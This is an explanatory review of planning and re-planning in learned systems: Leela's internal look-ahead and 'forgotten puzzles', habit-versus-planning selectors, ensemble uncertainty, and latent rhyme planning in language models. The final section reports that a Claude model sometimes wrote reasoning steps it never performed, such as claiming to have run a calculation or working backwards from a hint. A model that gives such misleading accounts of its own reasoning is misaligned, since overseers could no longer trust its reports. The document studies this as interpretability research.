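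Part of this effect is automatic, because the probabilities add up to one, so a drop in one move's probability raises the others. But the drop itself still needs an explanation. If the support for each first move depends on its own continuation, and the network chooses the move with more support, then it is in effect comparing two predicted lines. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because there are so few puzzles and many of them are not evenly balanced between the two moves.

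### Reading a preference from every layer

The experiments so far show that look-ahead influences Leela's output. Sandmann and colleagues asked whether it also determines the move, using the logit lens to read a move preference from every layer. To see the preference after layer 8, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the later rescaling steps, and passed the result to the usual policy output.

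They checked that these readings meant something by having them play chess against each other. The readings from layers 5, 10 and 13 had Elo ratings of 993, 1,082 and 1,670, and the complete network had 2,268, where a higher rating means a stronger player. Strength rose with depth, and most of the improvement after the early layers came at the end.

In one puzzle, the top-ranked move changes several times between layers. The solution is a knight sacrifice on g3. Early layers rank captures highest. The sacrifice ranks first at layer 6, a queen check that loses the queen for nothing then replaces it, and the sacrifice returns to first at layer 11. A rook move leads at layer 12, but the sacrifice leads again at layer 13 with 49% probability and finishes with 88%. Across ordinary positions, a layer's ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking until about layer 12.

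An observer who counted every such switch as re-planning would therefore find re-planning in nearly every position, even though only the preferred next move has changed.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sometimes a middle layer of Leela ranks the correct move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using much the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Leela could therefore continue the solution correctly, even though its final output did not rank the first move highest.

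In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the larger collection the share was 87.3%, though its difficulty filters probably favour sacrifices. In 68.3% of the collection, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Almost half of the solutions led to checkmate, and about half of those needed only two moves by the player.

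The look-ahead still seemed to work. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. They also compared a transplant at the third move's square with one at a random square, and by this criterion look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test. The table compares forgotten and solved puzzles on several other measures.

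| Measure | Solved | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best accuracy of the probe for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Median probability of the correct move, layer 13 | 46.9% | 26.2% |
| Median probability of the correct move, final output | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| Value output: chance of winning, at the puzzle position | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Value output: chance of winning, after the correct move | 88.6% | 75.6% |
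| Share of training-search visits on the correct move | 95.3% | 93.1% |

In the last row, the training search puts nearly all its visits on the solution. Leela is trained to match that search, so avoiding the sacrifice was wrong even by the standard of its training. Had these positions come up in training, they would have taught the network to play the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues think they most likely never did, and that a preference that is sensible in ordinary games carried over to positions where it fails.

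### Steering against safe play

To test this explanation, the researchers needed a measure of safe play. They took it from an older version of Stockfish, a chess engine whose evaluation consisted of separate handwritten terms for things like the safety of the king and threats to pieces. For each term c, they calculated how much a layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)]

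Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Late layers put more weight on moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

The researchers then used 10,000 positions from computer games to find the direction in the network's internal numbers that would strengthen its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. At layer 13, they pushed the numbers the opposite way. This raised the solve rate on the 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random pushes achieved far less. The same push recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose its direction or strength.

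### Does a preference override a plan?

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned preferences for safety override solutions the network has computed by looking ahead. This is plausible, but it holds only if look-ahead produced the answer in the middle layer, that answer was a solution, and a preference for safety removed it. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

A middle layer can rank the right move first for reasons other than look-ahead. Early and middle layers favour aggressive moves, and 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Rankings also vary so much across the many layers that some will put the solution first by chance. The researchers tested whether look-ahead mattered on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which it was present and the correct move was still ranked first at layer 13. Disabling the special link removed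 the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for the most active other link in the same head. Disabling a second look-ahead link as well raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for the comparison. These are minimum figures because information can take other routes. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the answer in a large minority of these puzzles, but the test doesn't show whether it was necessary in the rest.

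It is also unclear whether the network had a "solution". In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. But the researchers obtained these estimates by playing each move and running the network again on the new position. In the original position, the value output gives a loss a higher probability than a win. Sandmann and colleagues explain this by noting that the value reflects all the moves the policy might play, most of which don't win here. Even so, the value output from the original pass gives no sign that the network has recognised a winning position.

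It may therefore be more accurate to say that the network had a promising line which it had not checked thoroughly. A sacrifice gives up a piece immediately and works only if every later step does. If a short look-ahead is often wrong, it is sensible to give it limited weight against a general preference for safety, even though this causes errors in puzzles. The last layer helps more often than it hurts. On the solved puzzles, the reading from layer 13 picks the correct move only 76.7% of the time, so the last layer corrected about 5,500 of them. In about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles, layer 13 still ranked the correct move first and the last layer replaced it with a wrong one.

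A second plan could also have displaced the first. The look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles follow the continuation of the correct move, so they don't show whether the network also looked ahead from the quiet move it chose, or found a seemingly good defence to the sacrifice. If it rejected the sacrifice for either reason, the error would be mistaken deliberation rather than a habit overriding a plan.

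The steering result supports a role for safety preferences, but the effect is less specific than one would think from the 71.7% alone. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to restore. Steering makes Leela play more aggressively in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice or a check. Forgotten puzzles should also be easier to solve this way, because some layer of the network has already ranked the correct move first.

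Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety terms merely stand for captures and checks. Terms that distinguished such moves better tended to steer better, but three of the four safety terms steered better than this relationship predicted. They also report that a push at layer 2 towards attacking the opponent's king worked almost as well as the push at layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that the layer 2 push recovered, about three quarters of the gain appeared only in the final layer, which fits the idea that safety preferences act late.

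A more decisive experiment would steer the network while its look-ahead links are disabled. If steering no longer recovered the correct move, the recovery would depend on look-ahead. If it worked just as well, steering would only be increasing the network's preference for sacrifices. For now, a learned preference for safety is probably one major cause of forgotten puzzles. The researchers call it a primary cause, but say they cannot yet describe how the network implements it. They also ran the causal tests on only one network, although forgotten puzzles appear in several Leela networks.

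Reading the layers cannot settle these questions by itself. It shows which move the network would output if the remaining layers added nothing, but the network never acts on that intermediate output, and training never required the policy output to be computed from a middle layer. The method is useful for finding where an answer appears and disappears, but interventions are needed to establish why.

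### What this means for measurement

Every position passes through the same 15 layers, so response time cannot show whether Leela's network looked ahead. It does show search outside the network, because each additional position examined takes more time. The complete engine finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it may examine 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it may examine 2,048. But someone who timed only this outer search would conclude that the network's first suggestion involved no look-ahead, which the experiments contradict.

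Finding a plan inside a network also does not show that the plan controlled the action. In one forgotten mate in two, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%, which fell to 1.0% when the researchers disabled the single look-ahead link. The network preferred a different move with or without the link, even though the look-ahead was readable and affected the output, which would be enough to pass most tests for a working plan.

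To find out whether a planned line decided a particular action, one has to remove the line from the network's computation and see whether the network chooses a different action. One also has to make an equally large but unrelated change for comparison. The Sokoban researchers applied a similar standard when they edited a plan and checked where the agent went. In a forgotten puzzle, a monitor that only reads plans would report that Leela is about to sacrifice a knight, just before Leela makes a quiet move.

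## How can a system decide when to stop reacting and start planning?

Leela's network uses as much computation on an obvious recapture as on a difficult sacrifice. People and animals think longer about some choices than about others, and psychologists have proposed several rules for when they do so. Engineers have built systems in which a separate component chooses between a reactive policy and a planner. That component's log records when the planner ran, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour or internal activity.

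### What planning is worth

An animal that stops to plan loses time in which it could have collected other rewards. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, turn this into a rule. In their model, the habitual system stores a range of likely values for each action instead of a single number. The animal plans about action a when

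VPI(a) > R × τ

VPI(a), the value of perfect information, is the expected gain from learning the true value of a. R is the average reward per second, and τ is the number of seconds that planning takes.

Learning an action's true value only helps if it changes the choice. Suppose a rat can press a lever, which it values at 0.6, or pull a chain, whose value is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If the chain is worth 0.8, the rat gains 0.2 by finding this out. If the chain is worth 0.2, the rat presses the lever anyway and gains nothing. The value of perfect information (VPI) is therefore 0.1. If planning takes two seconds and the rat earns an average of 0.03 per second, it forgoes 0.06 by planning, so planning is worthwhile. If it earns 0.06 per second, it forgoes 0.12 and should press the lever without planning.

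With experience, the range for the chain might narrow to between 0.45 and 0.55. The chain can then no longer beat the lever, so the VPI falls to zero. The model thus explains why moderately trained rats respond to a spoiled food while extensively trained ones may not. It also explains why rats with two equally good actions stay sensitive, because the ranges of the two values keep overlapping. As further evidence that planning is linked to time, Keramati and colleagues cite rats that pause at a fork in a maze and look from one side to the other. The rats do this much less after long training.

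The rule decides when to plan using only the stored values, which can be precise but out of date, and this weakness matters for machines too. When the experimenter spoils the pellets, the well-trained rat's range for the lever's value stays as narrow as before, so the rule doesn't trigger planning even though planning would help. The model also assumes that planning gives perfect information, which would be wrong for an animal that misunderstands its environment.

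Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) raise a different objection in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Calculating how much thinking would help itself takes thinking, so a system might need another calculation to decide whether to do the first. Keramati and colleagues answer that a short formula gives the VPI without any search. Kool and colleagues instead propose that the brain learns from experience how much reward each kind of control brings in a given task, subtracts a penalty for planning, and favours the one with the higher value, which would make the decision to plan a habit.

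An experiment with varying rewards supports the cost-benefit view. A cue at the start of some trials announced that rewards would be five times as large. People planned more on these trials in a version of the two-step task where planning earns more. The larger rewards made no difference in the original version, where planning brings no advantage, so people weren't just thinking harder whenever more money was at stake. The result also counts against Daw and colleagues' 2005 account, in which the system with the less uncertain values takes control, because multiplying the rewards doesn't make either system more accurate.

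The decision to plan depends on how demanding planning is as well as on its benefit. In Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018), *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, 98 people chose routes to three planets with changing rewards. On some trials they picked a spaceship directly, and on others they first had to pick a space station, which determined the spaceships on offer. They could reach every planet on every trial, so the available rewards were the same. People relied more on habit when they had to pick a space station first.

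### Planning a few steps and then relying on habit

These rules choose between planning and habit, but one decision can use both. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people simulate the first k steps and use stored values for everything after that:

Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ Q_habit(s′, a′)

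The r terms are the rewards predicted for the first k steps, s′ is the situation the simulation reaches, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With k = 0, only the stored value remains, and the choice is purely habitual. As k grows, the stored value matters less. The search in the chess engine around Leela works similarly, examining some continuations and using the network's value output where it stops.

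To measure k, the researchers added a stage to the two-step task. People made two choices in a row, each followed by a common (70%) or rare (30%) transition, and arrived in one of four end states. Only one end state held a reward at a time, and the reward moved about every five trials. Suppose the first transition is common, the second is rare, and the person finds the reward. Someone who plans two steps ahead switches to the other first choice because it leads to that end state more reliably. Someone who plans one step ahead repeats the first choice because they look only as far as the middle state, whose stored value has just risen.

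Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another 15 had 700 milliseconds. A mixture of two-step and one-step planning, with no purely habitual part, best explained the first choices in both groups. One-step planning had more weight in the hurried group. At the second choice, where only one step remained, habit had a weight of 0.37 in the slower group and 0.59 in the hurried group.

The groups were small, and a habit that responds to the reward's last location could look like full planning here, as it can in the two-step task. Kool and colleagues add that time pressure may show only how far people can plan in 700 milliseconds, not how far they think it worthwhile to plan. Still, the results are hard to explain as a simple switch between two modes, and they provide a way to measure the spectrum between habit and planning by the number of steps simulated.

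### A selector that learns when to plan

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, built an artificial system with an explicit choice of this kind. It has three parts:

- a reactive policy, which is an ensemble of four neural networks that each propose an action in one forward pass
- a planner, which searches a perfect model of the environment to a short, medium or long horizon (5, 10 or 15 steps in most of the environments)
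- a selector, which chooses between one reactive action and a plan of one of the three lengths

The reactive networks learned by copying the planner's actions on half of the tasks in each environment, and the other half were unfamiliar to them. The selector learned from both halves through model-free reinforcement learning, so its choice is itself a learned response, much as Kool and colleagues propose for people.

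The selector receives an uncertainty score for the ensemble, the distance to the goal, and its own previous choice, along with the same information from the three decisions before. It does not receive the environment's state directly, because it might be as prone to errors in unfamiliar states as the reactive networks are.

Labiosa and Hanna measure everything in time. A reactive action costs one unit. A plan with horizon k costs

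αk + k = (1 + α)k

The first term is the planning time and the second is the time needed to carry out the plan. In most experiments α is 0.5, so a 15-step plan takes 7.5 units to make and 15 to carry out, or 22.5 in total. If the plan ends at the goal, reacting is better only if the reactive policy gets there in 22 steps or fewer, at most seven more than the plan. If the reactive policy needs 30 steps because it first walks into a dead end, planning would have saved 7.5 units. If the plan stops short of the goal, the comparison also has to include the remaining time to the goal.

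The formula treats long plans as needing fairly little computation. Three 5-step plans total 22.5 units, the same as one 15-step plan. With four possible moves per step, an exhaustive search would examine 1,024 sequences of five moves and about a billion sequences of fifteen. The planner's search algorithm, A*, avoids examining most of them, but real planning time would seldom grow in proportion to depth. Labiosa and Hanna mention counting the positions examined as an alternative measure of computation.

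The table shows the average time cost per episode for the selector and for four fixed strategies. Lower is better.

| Environment | Selector | Always react | Always short plan | Always medium plan | Always long plan | Reactive share of selector's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push (a small Sokoban) | 24.3 | 133.0 | 306.1 | 44.7 | 59.8 | 44.4% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 25.1 | 135.2 | 126.7 | 27.2 | 32.0 | 23.8% |
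| Fetch (a robot arm with obstacles) | 12.2 | 132.4 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 30.0 | 77.0% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 89.6 | 37.8 | 24.5 | 51.1% |
| Navigation (continuous movement) | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 20.0% |

The selector was best in all five, but it beat the best fixed strategy by only about 4% in Navigation and 8% in DoorKey. In Fetch, it cut the cost by more than half while mostly reacting. The reactive arm control evidently worked for much of an unfamiliar task but needed an occasional plan to finish it. In Navigation, the reactive policy sometimes got stuck on an obstacle, and the selector seems to have learned to call the planner when that happened.

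### What the selector relies on

Labiosa and Hanna retrained the selector without each of its inputs in turn. The average cost over the five environments rose from 24.1 to 43.5 without the history and to 36.8 without the uncertainty score. It rose only to 27.0 without the previous choice and to 25.7 without the distance to the goal.

Box Push, the only environment where a mistake can be irreversible, accounts for about nine tenths of the increase without the history and nearly four fifths of the increase without the uncertainty score. The score also matters in the Maze. Without it, the selector lost its advantage there, with a cost of 25.0, about the same as making a long plan every time.

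The researchers suggest that a selector without history cannot detect whether the reactive policy is making progress. This explanation is plausible for Fetch but less convincing for Box Push, where removing the distance to the goal slightly improved the result, from 24.3 to 20.9. History may help there in another way, perhaps by showing whether the uncertainty score is rising.

### Planning costs, noise and familiar tasks

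When Labiosa and Hanna raised the cost of planning, the selector reacted more often, even where the reactive policy was mediocre, but the proportions of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. Hurried people in the 2016 experiment responded differently, by planning less deeply. The cost formula probably explains part of the difference. Each step of a plan costs 1 + α whatever the plan's length, so raising α does little to favour shorter plans.

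In the discrete environments, noise sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one. At a noise level of 0.1, the reactive share across all environments rose from about 45% to 70%, while the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. Long plans are vulnerable to noise because the system carries out each plan to the end without checking whether it is still on course. If each action has a 10% chance of going wrong, a 15-action plan succeeds only about 21% of the time, compared with 59% for a five-action plan. The reactive policy chooses each action from the current state, so it can correct an error at once. With still more noise, the selector chose short and medium plans slightly more often again, because half of the tasks were still unfamiliar to the reactive networks.

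The shift towards reacting under noise is partly a result of this design, because a planner that could interrupt and revise its plans would cope better. Labiosa and Hanna cite other work on deciding when an existing plan is no longer valid, including *When to Replan?* by Honda and colleagues (2024). The systems in that work always plan, and decide only when to replan.

Increasing the share of familiar tasks also raised the reactive share roughly in step, and when every task was familiar, the selector stopped planning altogether.

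### Why the selector eventually stops planning

In a further experiment, the reactive networks kept learning. Each time the selector called the planner, the system stored the planner's actions and then trained the networks to copy them. The experiment covered only Box Push, DoorKey and the Maze. In all three, the ensemble's uncertainty fell and the selector moved to purely reactive control.

This is because, once the reactive networks can reproduce a 15-step route, following it reactively takes 15 units and planning it takes 22.5. Planning therefore removes the need for later planning, since it happens most in unfamiliar situations and produces training examples that make them familiar. Kool and colleagues describe a similar form of cooperation in theories of human learning, in which a planner simulates experiences that the habitual system learns from. They suggest that sleep and quiet rest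 would give people time for this.

The same design may therefore plan for half of its choices or for none, depending on the penalty for planning, the noise, the tasks and how long the reactive part has trained. A low planning rate could mean that the system has learned good responses, that the penalty for planning has become too high, or that the uncertainty score no longer rises when it should. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to compare systems on the same tasks with the same penalty, and record how well they perform.

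The rate also depends on whether it counts choices or actions. A selector that makes one reactive choice and one 15-step plan has reacted in half of its choices but in only one of its 16 actions. Labiosa and Hanna interpret the near-equal split in some environments as a sign that the selector separates familiar from unfamiliar tasks. The split is ambiguous evidence for this, because a familiar task can take a dozen reactive choices and an unfamiliar one a single plan. The experiment with different shares of familiar tasks supports their interpretation better.

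A network labelled "reactive" may still look ahead internally. Leela, like the reactive networks in Box Push, learned by imitating a search, and it acquired some look-ahead. The Box Push networks have only two hidden layers, so they have little room for anything similar, but a larger network trained this way might compare consequences even though its choice would be logged as a reaction.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

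The selector depends on the ensemble's uncertainty being high where the reactive policy is bad. For continuous movements, the score is the variance of the four networks' proposed actions. For discrete actions, it is the entropy of their average:

u = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

P(a) is the average probability that the networks give to action a. This score mixes two things, as a formula in Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, makes clear:

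entropy of the average = average entropy of each network + disagreement between networks

Suppose the agent comes to a fork in a maze.

| What the four networks output | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All give left 50% and right 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two give left 100%, two give right 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All give left 99%, but left is a dead end | 0.06 | 0 |

In the first case, planning wastes time if both directions are equally good, yet the score is as high as in the second case. The third case is more dangerous because all the networks are wrong in the same way, so neither measure prompts the selector to plan. This resembles the case of the well-trained rat, whose stored value is precise but out of date.

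The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes ensembles as the usual gold standard for estimating uncertainty, including for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although their advantage shrinks once single networks give well-calibrated probabilities. But an ensemble never compares an input with its training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers engineering models, points out that the method works only if the networks respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, and that strongly correlated networks give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared answer is wrong.

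*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found such a failure in networks that process graphs. The ensemble members learned nearly the same function despite different random starting points, and they kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. In Labiosa and Hanna's system, all four networks copy the same planner on the same tasks, which could also make their errors similar.

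Li and colleagues argue that the difficulty is more basic, because a network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only what distinguishes the two. It may confidently call an aeroplane a dog, because its training never required it to recognise that an aeroplane is neither. It can also be uncertain about a familiar photograph that shows several objects. When thresholds on scores of this kind were set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 image classifiers.

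More training data may make the problem worse. As familiar data accumulates, an ideal learner becomes more certain of its weights, so it also becomes more certain about inputs unlike anything it has learned from. Li and colleagues showed this by applying an approximate method to a classifier's last layer. They did not test policies, but a policy network likewise learns only the features that help it choose actions.

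In the experiment where the reactive networks kept learning, lower uncertainty went with better performance because the networks had trained on those tasks. That doesn't establish that uncertainty would rise again on a new kind of maze. The selector was also trained on the "unfamiliar" tasks, so the results do not show how it would respond to inputs that are new to every part of the system.

The distance to the goal can serve as a second warning. If the networks choose moves with high confidence but lead the agent into a dead end, the distance stops shrinking, and the selector can call the planner after a few wasted steps. In Box Push, this warning would come too late if a box were already stuck in a corner. A correct route may also lead away from the goal for a while, which could trigger a false warning.

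### Detecting novelty in robot policies

Evidence from actual policies comes mainly from robotics. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that small prediction errors can take a robot into states its training did not cover, where it makes further errors. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine scores for detecting this in robots that had learned tasks such as folding a towel from human demonstrations.

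One of the better scores uses two extra networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on data from successful demonstrations. The second network tends to be less accurate on unfamiliar data, so the size of its error indicates how new the input is. The most consistent score estimates how likely the robot's observations would be among the successful demonstrations. Both scores measure unfamiliarity more directly than ensemble disagreement does.

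Xu and colleagues left out ensembles because earlier work had found that the two-network method worked better, and because running several large policies takes a lot of compute. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures a method flags and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots.

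These figures are for predicting failure, and an unfamiliar situation does not always lead to failure. The real robots sometimes folded a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or cleaned up with a green towel after training only on white and grey ones. When the researchers set the alarm level using only familiar conditions, some methods flagged nearly every run in the new conditions, including the successful ones. Some learned scores also depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

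For a selector, a false alarm wastes some planning time, while failing to plan when needed may ruin the whole task. It could therefore tolerate a fairly imprecise novelty score, especially when planning is quick. But novelty alone doesn't justify planning, which helps only if the reactive action is poor and the planner's action is better. Labiosa and Hanna gave their planner a perfect model, so the second condition was nearly always met. A learned model may be wrong about the same unfamiliar input, so the system could take longer and still choose badly. Labiosa and Hanna cite evidence that learned models generalise better than reactive policies, and name testing learned models as the next step.

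A useful test would include three kinds of situation: familiar ones, new ones that the reactive policy handles well, and new ones where it fails. A good selector should call the planner mainly in the third kind. The experimenter should keep some of the new situations out of the selector's training as well as the policy's.

### Other explicit switches

*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) also divides work between fast and slow parts, and uses "metacognitive" to mean reasoning about the system's own thinking. Labiosa and Hanna place it among approaches that typically switch by a hand-designed rule or a signal of prediction error, and that don't count the computation needed for planning. A hand-written rule such as "plan if uncertainty exceeds 0.5" is easier to inspect than a trained selector, but it would not adjust by itself if planning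 became slower or the reactive part improved.

Some robots have a small, fast model on board and a larger, slower one in a data centre. Labiosa and Hanna give Gemini Robotics (2025) as an example, and suggest that a selector like theirs could learn to divide work between the two. A record of which model was in control shows how much computation such a robot used, but not whether it deliberated, since the large model may just have learned better responses.

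Language models can also choose whether to write out their reasoning before they answer. Labiosa and Hanna cite *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri et al., 2025) and *Thinkless* (Fang et al., 2025), which train this choice into the model itself. They think this makes the methods less adaptable than a separate selector. They also cite *RouteLLM* (Ong et al., 2025), which uses a separate controller to send each request to a larger or a smaller model. However, that controller learned from people's preferences between answers, not from the results of its own choices.

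A separate selector also makes the choice easier to study, because researchers can change the uncertainty score it receives and see whether it calls the planner. When the language model makes the choice itself, they can see whether it wrote out its reasoning, but the cause is harder to isolate because the same weights also produce the answer.

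## What does a language model's written reasoning show about re-planning?

Leela and the Sokoban networks do all their planning internally. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers also produces text that may describe plans, doubts and changes of course. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes another forward pass, so a longer text gives the model more serial steps. The last layer's results can return to the first layer only as a token that the next pass reads.

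Suppose a model has to follow a parcel through 200 moves, and each move depends on which room the parcel is in. If the model can work out five moves in one pass, it can finish the task by writing down the room after every fifth move.

Planning should benefit from written reasoning. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite a theoretical result about Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe problems in which an agent chooses a series of actions. Under widely believed assumptions, a computation with few serial steps can't solve these problems in general, even if much of it runs in parallel. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. Such a network could still look a few moves ahead, as Leela does.

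### When the text changes course

An assistant has to book a train for a meeting at 11:00. In its written reasoning, it proposes the 9:40, works out that this train arrives too late, writes "wait", and settles on the 8:10, which it then books. This is good evidence of re-planning because the first plan was in the text, where every later forward pass could use it, and the booking matched the plan that replaced it.

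But the model may have chosen the 8:10 before it wrote anything about the 9:40, in which case writing about the 9:40 didn't affect the choice. It may also be reproducing a memorised false start and its correction. Sometimes "wait" only introduces a check, and the model keeps its original plan.

Other signs are harder to interpret. If a subgoal disappears from the text, the model may have dropped it, finished it or lost track of it. If the model abandons algebra and starts trying numbers, it has replaced some future reasoning steps, but this is re-planning only if those steps count as actions. A model planning a trip can also switch to a different train without the text mentioning the change.

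Experiments can separate some of these cases. An experimenter could stop the reasoning just before "wait" and ask for an immediate booking. If the model picks the 8:10 in most repetitions, it made the decision before writing the text that appears to explain it. The experimenter could also change the calculated arrival time in the reasoning so that the 9:40 seems to arrive early enough, then let the model continue. If it still books the 8:10 without comment, the written calculation probably didn't matter. A careful model might notice the false figure and correct it, so the experimenter has to read what comes next. To catch recitation, the experimenter could change the timetable so that the 9:40 really is early enough. A model that still writes "wait" and rejects the train is following a familiar pattern, unless it has misread the timetable.

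Such edits need a control, because rewording the reasoning can lower performance even when the meaning stays the same. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by von Recum and colleagues in which rewording moderately reduced performance, partly by removing hedging words. A drop after an edit is therefore informative only if it exceeds the drop after a rewording that keeps the meaning.

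### A rhyme chosen before the line

Planning can also happen without leaving any trace in the text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it had written any of the second line, its features (patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

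When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. According to the technical paper on Transformer Circuits Thread, the edit worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, so they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

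The model therefore had a plan in the sense used here, because it represented a future word and this influenced the words leading up to it. Two candidates were active at once, which suggests a choice between alternatives, but the experiments don't show that the model compared how the two lines would turn out. They also don't show it re-planning on its own, because it changed its ending only when the researchers changed its internal activity. If it had switched from "rabbit" to "habit" by itself at the line break, a reader could not have told from the poem.

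### How general is unwritten planning?

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents a future word early and that representation influences all the tokens leading up to the word. It contrasts this with improvisation, in which the model picks a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide the planning requirement into two conditions. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write the word later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

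They require causal evidence because a future word may be predictable without planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many tokens ahead, even though the model only needs to add two each time.

Their simplest test uses sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The two smallest always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in over 80% of the sentences that needed it, and it had features for the planned noun. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. In the sentences where models had failed, making the features five times as strong raised the probability of "an" considerably, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features did not help.

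This plan is only one or two words long. To study longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, it typically attended to the end of the first and retrieved the sound it had to match. When the researchers replaced that sound with another, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases.

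The researchers then checked whether the rest of the line had prepared for the rhyme. They removed the last word from lines written with and without the replacement, then steered the models towards the new sound as they finished each line. The models found the new rhyme about equally often either way, so the altered lines were no better suited to it. The models mostly planned forward, towards the rhyme, but not backward, by choosing earlier words to prepare for it. A few features were exceptions, such as one for "night" that became active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during ordinary stories, larger models more often adapted the surrounding words, but few outputs contained the word, prepared for it and also made sense.

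Other results vary with the method and the size of the model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme and found information about it concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break. It emerged at the line break only in larger models, across the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and mechanisms similar to those in Haiku.

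*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no such plan in several small open models. Across 8,640 lines, edits at the line break almost always changed the next token, but their effect had disappeared six words later, and they did not determine the rhyme. The study concludes that these models choose the rhyme as they write it. It acknowledges that planning may begin somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Haiku, or that the models may hold plans in a form its method cannot detect.

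These findings conflict less than they seem to. A model may carry the required sound forward from the first line, choose a specific word in advance, or adapt the line to lead up to that word. Only the third is the kind of planning that Anthropic reported. The trend with size suggests that the much larger models in use today plan more of what they write, but the studies did not test models close to that size. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that the training method matters. In ordinary text prediction, the training text supplies the correct "an" even if the model failed to choose it, so poor preparation does little harm. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own text must continue from its own mistakes, and may face more pressure to plan.

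### Explanations that do not match the computation

A language model sometimes writes out steps that it did not perform. When Anthropic asked a Claude model for the square root of 0.64, the model really did compute the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

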